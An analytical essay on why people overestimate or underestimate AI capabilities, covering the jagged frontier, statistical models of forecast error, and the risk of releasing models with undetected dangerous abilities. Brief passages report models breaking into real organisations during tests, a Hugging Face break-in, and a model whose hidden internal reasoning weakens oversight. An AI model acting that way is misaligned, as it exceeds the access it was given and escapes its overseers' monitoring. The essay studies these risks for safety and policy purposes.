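Staff can overrate a model even after they start using it. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company checked, each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. But Anthropic notes that it concentrated on checking positive claims. If nobody also checks for contributions that staff overlooked or credited to themselves, most corrections will be downward.

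In an informal survey of 18 Anthropic staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so with three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic disagreed, and suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. The company may be right, but the answers show that colleagues who use the same model every day can disagree about what it can do.

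The table sorts the main cases by the kind of mistake and the direction of the surprise for the developer.

| Case | Kind of mistake | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Unknown capability | Upward |
| Mythos Preview's exploits | Possibly underestimated strength | Unknown for Anthropic, upward for AISI |
| Astra's Critical rating | None by the time of release | None at release |
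| Hugging Face break-in | Unexpected use of a known capability | Upward |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | Unexpected use of a known capability | No clear surprise about ability |
| Orion, Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth | Overestimated strength | Downward |
| Early claims about Mythos Preview's research | Overestimated strength | Downward |

METR later found that Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up. This might be another case of underestimated strength, although it concerns the company's progress more than any one model.

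### Misses that nobody has found

None of the 2026 cases clearly involves a developer releasing a model to the public without knowing about a dangerous capability. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers can report only the misses they know about. A model with an undiscovered ability looks the same as one without it until someone finds the prompt or scaffold that brings it out.

Ordinary bad luck can produce the same false reassurance. Opus 4.6 wrote a working Firefox exploit in no more than about 1% of its attempts, so a tester who had stopped after 50 would probably have seen no successes at all. If a model fails *n* times in a row, the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

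*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 250 failures, *p* is about 1.2%. If the true success rate is 0.5%, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the tester gets as much out of the model as the attacker does, which is doubtful when a new scaffold can more than double a score.

False alarms can also stay hidden. If OpenAI has overrated Astra, few outsiders could show it, because the company restricts access to the relevant abilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it could describe only a small fraction of the flaws the model had found, because more than 99% of them were still unpatched.

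The other gap is in the record of what developers expected. Anthropic and OpenAI have published many test results for their models, but no probabilities from before training that anyone could score as Prieto scored the Metaculus forecasts. Companies might not want rivals to see such forecasts, but they could keep them secret until after a model's release and still prove when they made them. Carlini and colleagues did this with security flaws they could not yet disclose by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. A developer could do the same with its forecast for a new model.

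## Uneven ability across tasks as a cause of both kinds of surprise

The same AI system can surprise people by doing better than expected on some tasks and worse on others. Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat AISI's trend for hacking ability, but it contributed less to research than some of the company's staff had claimed. One explanation is that AI is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find equally hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier.

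### The consultant experiment

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. They used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

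About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The others had to tell a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Interviews with the company's staff contained details that changed the answer its spreadsheet seemed to give.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
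|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 made consultants better and faster at the shoe tasks but more likely to get the brand task wrong. It also made their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when wrong, so a manager reading them could easily have overestimated the AI. The guidance may have made the errors more common, though the difference between 71% and 60% could be due to chance.

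The improvement was smaller, at 12–14%, when product design students with footwear experience rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas. In the main analysis of overall quality, it was 30–34%.

The experiment can't measure how much of a consultant's work GPT-4 could do, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose tasks on opposite sides of the frontier. Only one task was beyond it. According to One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, GPT-4 was "surprisingly capable", which made it hard to design a task where skilled people would consistently beat it. The researchers were therefore surprised upward while preparing a task on which many consultants would trust GPT-4 too much.

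### Moravec's observation

This pattern is much older than language models. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that AI could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. High-level reasoning took much less computation than low-level perception. People can easily expect the opposite, because they see without effort and find mathematics hard.

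Language models have shown stranger combinations of strengths and weaknesses. In 2020, GPT-3 could do complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which people expect computers to do well. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner points out that models from a year earlier could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. She also describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop at Anthropic's office. It set prices and discussed orders with customers, but it passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15. Newer models may not make these particular mistakes.

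### Scatter without bias

A simple model shows how unevenness can cause both kinds of surprise. Suppose we adjust the scores on many different tasks so that a person of a given general ability would get about the same score on each. An AI system's score on task *i* is

*a*ᵢ = *g* + *d*ᵢ

where *g* is its general level and *d*ᵢ is how far it deviates from that level on this task. An observer who expects the system's skills to go together as a person's do will forecast the same score, *f*, for every task. Her error on each task is then

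*a*ᵢ − *f* = (*g* − *f*) + *d*ᵢ

A forecaster's error on a task comes partly from misjudging the system's general level and partly from the system's uneven ability across tasks. If she judges the general level correctly and the deviations from it average zero, she will be right on average but wrong on most individual tasks.

For example, suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 60 on each of 1,000 tasks, and the system's general level really is 60. If its scores deviate from 60 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the system will score above 80 on about 23 tasks and below 40 on about 23 others. A journalist could write one article about the high scores and another about the low ones, and both would be accurate.

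Morris and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between these two skills among people is 0.6. Someone who knew only the mathematics result would forecast 0.6 × 1.99, or about 1.2, for the puzzles, and the model would score 2.2 below that forecast. Someone who knew only the puzzle result would forecast −0.6 for mathematics, and the model would beat that by 2.6. The true gap between the two skills is probably wider, because people who enter mathematics competitions are much better at mathematics than the general public.

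### Which tasks an observer sees

Nobody sees all 1,000 tasks. If two people each try the system in the example on 20 random tasks, and one reports their highest score while the other reports their lowest, those scores will average about 79 and 41, respectively. Both reports would be accurate, but readers could reasonably think the two people had tested different systems.

Product reviewers similarly try ordinary chores. Newport, for example, described ChatGPT agent's 14-minute struggle with a drop-down menu. People who test for dangerous abilities instead look for peaks in performance, and Morris and colleagues note that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on detecting them.

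The choice of task can also determine the direction of a surprise in advance. Almost anyone can select a value from a menu, so a reviewer expects an agent to succeed nearly every time, and any large surprise has to be downward. If an evaluator expects a model to fail at writing a working exploit, the only possible surprise is upward.

People may also choose the evidence that suits them. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) observes that some people prefer to judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this preference seems to closely match how capable they think AI is overall. He offers no data, but if he is right, two people could watch the same system for years without agreeing.

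Performance can be uneven even within a single task. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in a prompt's wording or length can turn success into failure in ways that are hard to predict.

### Whether the profile is getting smoother

Surprises of both kinds would become smaller if AI's strengths and weaknesses across tasks were more like a person's. Morris and colleagues propose measuring this unevenness with a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation across tasks of a model's results relative to human performance. On the two tasks above, the index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the puzzle score rose from 41% to 75%.

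They present this only as an illustration, and its design makes it tend to fall. A perfect score on the mathematics competition would be only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, so the stronger skill had little room to improve. Any index based on tests that models have nearly mastered has the same problem.

There is more evidence on whether models that score well on one benchmark also score well on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so a model's rank on one accounts for roughly half the variation in ranks on another. The correlation is only slightly lower for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) than for those in the same category (0.79). However, many of the pairs have few models in common, and including models released years apart raises the correlations because such models rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

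Researchers also use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a "general capability" component captures about half of the variation. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five older benchmarks, or 77% after removing the general improvement over time. The equivalent figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40–60%.

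Krakauer also compared models from different periods on four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Variation captured by one component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% suggests that models have become more specialised since developers began training them to reason step by step. But four models with unrelated scores on four benchmarks would produce about 60% by chance. The newest models also score close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, so the remaining differences between them may be mostly noise. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

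These correlations don't directly measure the jagged frontier anyway, because high correlations show that models resemble one another, not that they resemble people. If every model were 30 points worse at visual puzzles than at mathematics, and newer models improved equally at both, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, but each model would still be far more uneven than a person.

If all models have the same weak spots, forecasters who have watched several generations can stop using human difficulty as a guide. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 apparently still relied on it, since they expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI would reach.

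How much experience helps depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them. Epoch found a small second component that mostly separates Claude models from the rest. Claude models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding, so Epoch counts it as slight evidence for the contingent world. In such a world, a neglected skill could stay weak for years and then improve suddenly when a developer pays for the training.

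### Weak spots as bottlenecks

Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultant experiment, expects this unevenness to last and to keep AI from taking over whole jobs. In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, he describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years. The system was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but the process still needed a person.

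The scatter model can include bottlenecks. Suppose a job needs ten skills and an AI system does the job only as well as its weakest skill allows. If the system's general level is 60 and its skills deviate independently as before, its weakest skill will score about 45 on average. An employer who forecasts 60 for the job will be disappointed, even though the system's average ability is 60. If the developer then raises the weakest skill to 60, the system's performance on the job will rise by about five points, to the level of its second-weakest skill, while the average of the ten skills will rise by only one and a half points.

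Mollick thinks such jumps will keep happening as developers concentrate on whatever is holding a system back. In his example, slide presentations, models had been able to summarise a source for over a year, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. Presentations improved suddenly when Google's image generator became good enough to draw a whole slide. People who had seen the earlier attempts could have been surprised by how good the new slides were, even though the system's ability to summarise had hardly changed.

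He also reports that the writer Tomas Pueyo disagrees and thinks AI's general level will rise so fast that its unevenness won't matter. A relative weakness is harmless once AI is better than any person even at its worst skill. In the example above, a general level of about 75 would bring the weakest of the ten skills up to 60 on average. Unevenness would then delay automation without preventing it. But this assumes all the skills improve together, and Mollick argues that AI's memory for new tasks has barely improved.

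Toner gives several reasons to expect lasting unevenness besides the difficulty of training models on tasks that a computer can't check. Some work depends on information that nobody can paste into a prompt, such as which university administrator will approve an exception. Some work has to withstand people trying to make the AI fail, and some is physical. She stresses that none of this implies slow or uneventful progress, and that AI could eventually outperform people at most or all tasks.

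### What scatter leaves unexplained

The scatter model fits the 2016 survey of AI researchers fairly well, since some milestones came early, others came late, and neither direction clearly dominated. But it is easy to explain any result afterwards by saying the task was unusually easy or hard for AI. To test the model properly, someone would have to predict before a system's release which tasks it would do unusually well or badly.

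If the deviations are symmetrical, unevenness alone can't explain why errors keep falling mostly in one direction. That pattern usually means observers have misjudged the system's general level, and even a small misjudgment can make most of the large surprises go the same way. If the observer in the example still forecasts 60 but the system's general level is 65, about 67 tasks will beat her forecast by more than 20 points and only about six will fall that far short. Large upward surprises will outnumber large downward ones by 11 to one, even though 31% of all tasks still fall short of her forecast. The superforecasters' low forecasts on several benchmarks at once look more like a misjudged general level than the effect of uneven ability.

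Unevenness also doesn't easily explain repeated errors about the same task. Driving may well be much harder for AI than people first assumed, which could explain Musk's first missed deadline. But missing it gave him evidence that the task was harder than he thought, and he could have allowed for that in his next forecast. His later misses need another explanation, such as his interest in selling cars.

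Even when forecasts have no general bias, a count of surprises can favor one direction if errors in one direction are rarer but larger than errors in the other. Suppose a system beats the forecast by 27 points on 100 tasks and falls 3 points short on the other 900, so that the average error is zero. Nine of every ten surprises would be downward, but all of the large ones would be upward.

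## What the balance implies for deploying dangerous systems unknowingly

Sceptics can find reassurance in the record of overestimates. If developers usually overestimate what their systems can do, most warnings of danger will be false, and developers will rarely overlook a real danger. When such a developer looks hard for a dangerous ability and finds none, the negative result deserves extra trust because it goes against the developer's usual bias.

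The weak point is that a company can gain from exaggerating how useful a model is without gaining from exaggerating how dangerous it is. A company that fears the scrutiny a high hacking score might attract, as many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected, has a reason not to test its model's hacking ability too thoroughly.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 in 2019 as "outsized caution", which is close to the sceptics' view. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument that estimates of AI risk lack a sound basis like the records insurers use to set prices. But neither shows that developers rarely miss a dangerous capability.

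Other writers worry more about underestimates. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that developers could unintentionally train a model with skills in hacking or weapons design. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and explains that particular abilities can improve quite suddenly, even though a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation and data. Users have also got more out of released models than the developers expected.

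Grey and Segerie (2025) claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that researchers have consistently underestimated AI for over a decade. Their recent examples are mostly benchmarks and other tests of language models, which are the strongest evidence for upward surprises, and they leave out the missed deadlines for self-driving cars. They also count Steinhardt's forecast of the 2023 MATH score as an underestimate, although the result was slightly below his median.

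Careful researchers can underestimate AI by studying outdated models. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) sampled ten papers analysing language models, all from a 2021 conference. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which Google released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Anyone who relied on such papers could easily assume that newer models share BERT's weaknesses. Bowman accepts that hype is also a problem, and his evidence concerns academics more than developers.

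### What a tally of errors leaves out

Suppose evaluators make 100 judgements about whether a model has a dangerous capability. The capability is absent in 90 cases and present in 10. The evaluators raise false alarms in 30% of the cases where it is absent and miss it in 20% of the cases where it is present.

| | Judged present | Judged absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability present | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
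| Capability absent | 27 (false alarms) | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Overestimates outnumber underestimates by 27 to 2, yet the evaluators miss one dangerous capability in five. Only two of their 65 "absent" verdicts are wrong, or about 3%, but that low rate depends on dangerous capabilities being rare. If 50 of the 100 models had the capability and the evaluators were as good as before, they would raise 15 false alarms and miss ten cases, and 22% of their "absent" verdicts would be wrong. If 80 models had it, misses would outnumber false alarms by 16 to 6.

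A long history of false alarms may reflect a time when few models could do anything dangerous. As models improve, the balance can shift towards missed dangers even if people's judgment gets no worse.

The same tally of 27 false alarms and two misses can also come from very different miss rates. If only two of the 100 models had the capability, the evaluators missed every dangerous model. If 40 had it, they missed one in 20. To find the miss rate, we need to know how many dangerous models the evaluators correctly identified, and a list of surprises leaves those out.

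One way to measure how often testers miss abilities is to hide some in models on purpose. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) suggests doing this to check that detection methods work. If testers failed to find four of 20 hidden abilities, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. Deliberately hidden abilities might also be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

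### Many releases

A small risk can add up over many releases. If each release carries a 1% chance of a serious miss, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 releases is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure. Sceptics can also object that releases are not independent. OpenAI argues that AI develops continuously, so a company can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth with each release, the chance of at least one serious miss in 50 releases would be 17%. But if more capable models were harder to test and the risk rose by a twentieth each time, that chance would be 88%.

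Learning from the last model works best when the next one is similar. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, doubted that OpenAI's models would always change so little. Astra may be an example of a larger change. According to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), reports that it does some of its reasoning in internal calculations instead of readable text worried researchers. If those reports are right, methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning would work less well on Astra than on earlier models.

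One flaw in a developer's tests can also affect many releases. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a flaw makes the developer miss a danger in all 50 models, and otherwise it misses nothing. The developer is then less likely to miss anything than if the releases were independent, but if it does, there will be 50 misses. The expected number of misses is 0.5 in both cases.

Another objection is that most misses won't cause a disaster. AI as Normal Technology stresses the long causal chain between a capability increase and its effects on society. Suppose the 1% covers misses of every size, only one in five is large enough to cause a disaster, and people notice three-quarters of the large ones in time. The risk of disaster is then 0.05% per release, or about 2.5% over 50 independent releases.

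There is some theoretical support for expecting large misses to be rarer. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place systems on a single scale of danger and treat the highest level that tests detect as a lower bound. If a system's true level is *y* and the danger threshold is *y*\*, the chance that tests fail to show that it has crossed the threshold is

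*P*(miss) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with *u* running from *y*\* to *y*

Here *r*(*u*) is how sensitive the tests are at level *u*. If the sensitivity is 2 at every level, tests will miss 37% of systems that are half a unit past the threshold but only 2% of those that are two units past it. The miss rate falls like this only if there are good tests above the threshold. If there are none, *r* is zero there and the tests will miss every system, however dangerous it is. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem with Mythos Preview, which was too good at writing exploits for any public benchmark to measure.

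Discovering a danger that tests failed to detect helps most when the developer can still restrict the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. A developer can't do this after publishing a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model without reporting any safety tests. Transformer thinks v3.2 probably isn't capable enough to be dangerous, but warns that releasing a later model this way could be disastrous.

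Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, is an earlier example of the problem. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. It isn't clear what the developers knew beforehand, but the discovery came too late for anyone to take the model back, and its eventual withdrawal did not stop copies from circulating.

The speed at which AI spreads also affects how much time people have to notice a missed capability. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly. If AI spreads quickly, a missed capability could be in wide use before anyone finds it.

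### When rare misses outweigh frequent false alarms

The expected loss from an error is its frequency multiplied by its average severity. In the table above, the two misses do more harm in total than the 27 false alarms if

2 × cost of a miss > 27 × cost of a false alarm

A miss therefore has to cost more than 13.5 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs a company $100 million in delayed sales, the break-even cost of a miss is $1.35 billion. A bad enough cyberattack could plausibly cost more than that, but most misses might cost far less.

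If developers also withheld the 65 models they had judged safe, they would block 63 harmless models to stop two dangerous ones. That would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model did more than 31.5 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one, so this comparison doesn't show that developers should be as cautious as possible.

People can also invent severity figures to win arguments. Someone who claims that a miss would cost a quadrillion dollars can justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the miss. Even careful estimates can be unstable. In the first of the biosecurity surveys, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths 1.2 percentage points higher if AI matched top virologists, which implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. But the median forecast in the second survey, made after AI had matched top virologists, implied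 no extra deaths.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the basis for such numbers. A break-even ratio is more useful than a single estimate of the loss, because people who disagree about catastrophes can still ask whether a miss would be 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But the ratio depends on the miss rate, which nobody knows.

Others think uncertainty is a reason for caution. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. This argument doesn't require a precise probability, but sceptics who think the chance is negligible will reject its premise.

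### GPT-2 and the cost of a false alarm

GPT-2 is the usual example of excessive caution. In February 2019 OpenAI said the model was good at writing realistic text but withheld the full version, partly for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. It first released a version 8% of the full size, then versions about a quarter and half the full size, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI said that malicious use of the half-sized version could change its plan to release the rest. It published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

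Critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model himself, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to be very useful, but said it might set a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw setting a precedent as much of the point, and said the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research.

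By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. But the ability it feared was at least partly real. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10. Another group showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. GPT-2 was therefore only partly a false alarm. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the amount of misuse more than the model's abilities.

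The full GPT-2 model came out nine months late, and by then other developers had released larger ones, so the delay itself probably did little harm. The damage to trust is harder to measure. Bowman argues that people who see a system working well will stop listening to researchers who said it didn't work, even when those researchers correctly warn that it does harm. False alarms could have a similar effect. An official who remembers the fuss about GPT-2 might dismiss a developer's correct warning about a dangerous model.

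Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the release of GPT-2, rejects the company's later account of it. He said on X that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, just as it now recommends. According to Nolan, he feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that requires "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people can act. He was defending a decision he had helped make, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer delays.

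OpenAI found that people often misused its language models in ways other than those it had feared most. A developer can therefore raise a false alarm about one kind of misuse while missing another.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Some developers now add safeguards before they are sure that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. With Astra, OpenAI tightened its controls several weeks before it was confident of the Critical rating.

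Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) report that the company did not consider the model's worrying behaviour a major new risk, but still strengthened protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

Precaution of this kind deliberately accepts more false alarms in order to reduce misses. Suppose the evaluators in the table start treating doubtful cases as dangerous, which raises their false alarm rate from 30% to 50% and cuts their miss rate from 20% to 5%. They will now average 45 false alarms and 0.5 misses, a ratio of 90 to one instead of 13.5 to one. They overlook far fewer dangerous models than before, but a sceptic who looked only at the tally would conclude that they had become much worse at judging AI. The change prevents 1.5 misses and adds 18 false alarms,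 so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

Safety margins work similarly. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, meant to give notice before a model reaches the more dangerous level. A margin is useful only if it is wide compared with the progress models make between tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with another model that November. At that pace, models would cross a 20-point margin in about five weeks.

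Outside testers can also catch a developer's mistakes. If a developer and an outside tester each miss 20% of dangerous capabilities independently, only 4% will be missed by both. If they use the same methods and make the same mistakes, they will still miss 20%. Outside testers can underestimate a model too, as AISI's limit on how much text a model may process shows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of testing frontier models as still in its infancy and notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities and unexpected limitations after deployment.

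Developers can also wait before using a new model themselves. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control*, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Dario Amodei said the delay was proactive rather than a response to an incident. Two weeks may be too short to reveal a rare problem, since Anthropic apparently took months to discover that its models had broken into real organisations during tests.

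### Dangerous systems deployed knowingly

A developer can also deploy a dangerous system while knowing what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists three ways for testing to fail: nobody detects a capability, people misunderstand its significance, or the results are accurate but other priorities override them. Better tests mainly help with the first. OpenAI knew about Astra's hacking abilities and released it after rating it Critical, so the public's safety depends on whether the restrictions on those abilities work.

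Grey and Segerie compare the third kind of failure to Ford's handling of the Pinto. By their account, the company knew the car's fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision but calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall. They argue that competition could lead AI companies to make similar choices. Transformer adds that if one company releases dangerous models, its rivals will find it easier to justify doing the same.

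Companies can also hold a model back because of what they know about it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think some of their unreleased models may never reach the public. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had not stopped releasing models altogether.

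The sceptics' argument doesn't address these decisions. Suppose the developers in the original table release all the models they judge safe and, under commercial pressure, a quarter of the dangerous models they correctly identify. They will release two dangerous models by mistake and two knowingly. Perfect tests would eliminate the mistakes, but under the same pressure the developers would knowingly release a quarter of all ten dangerous models, or 2.5 on average.
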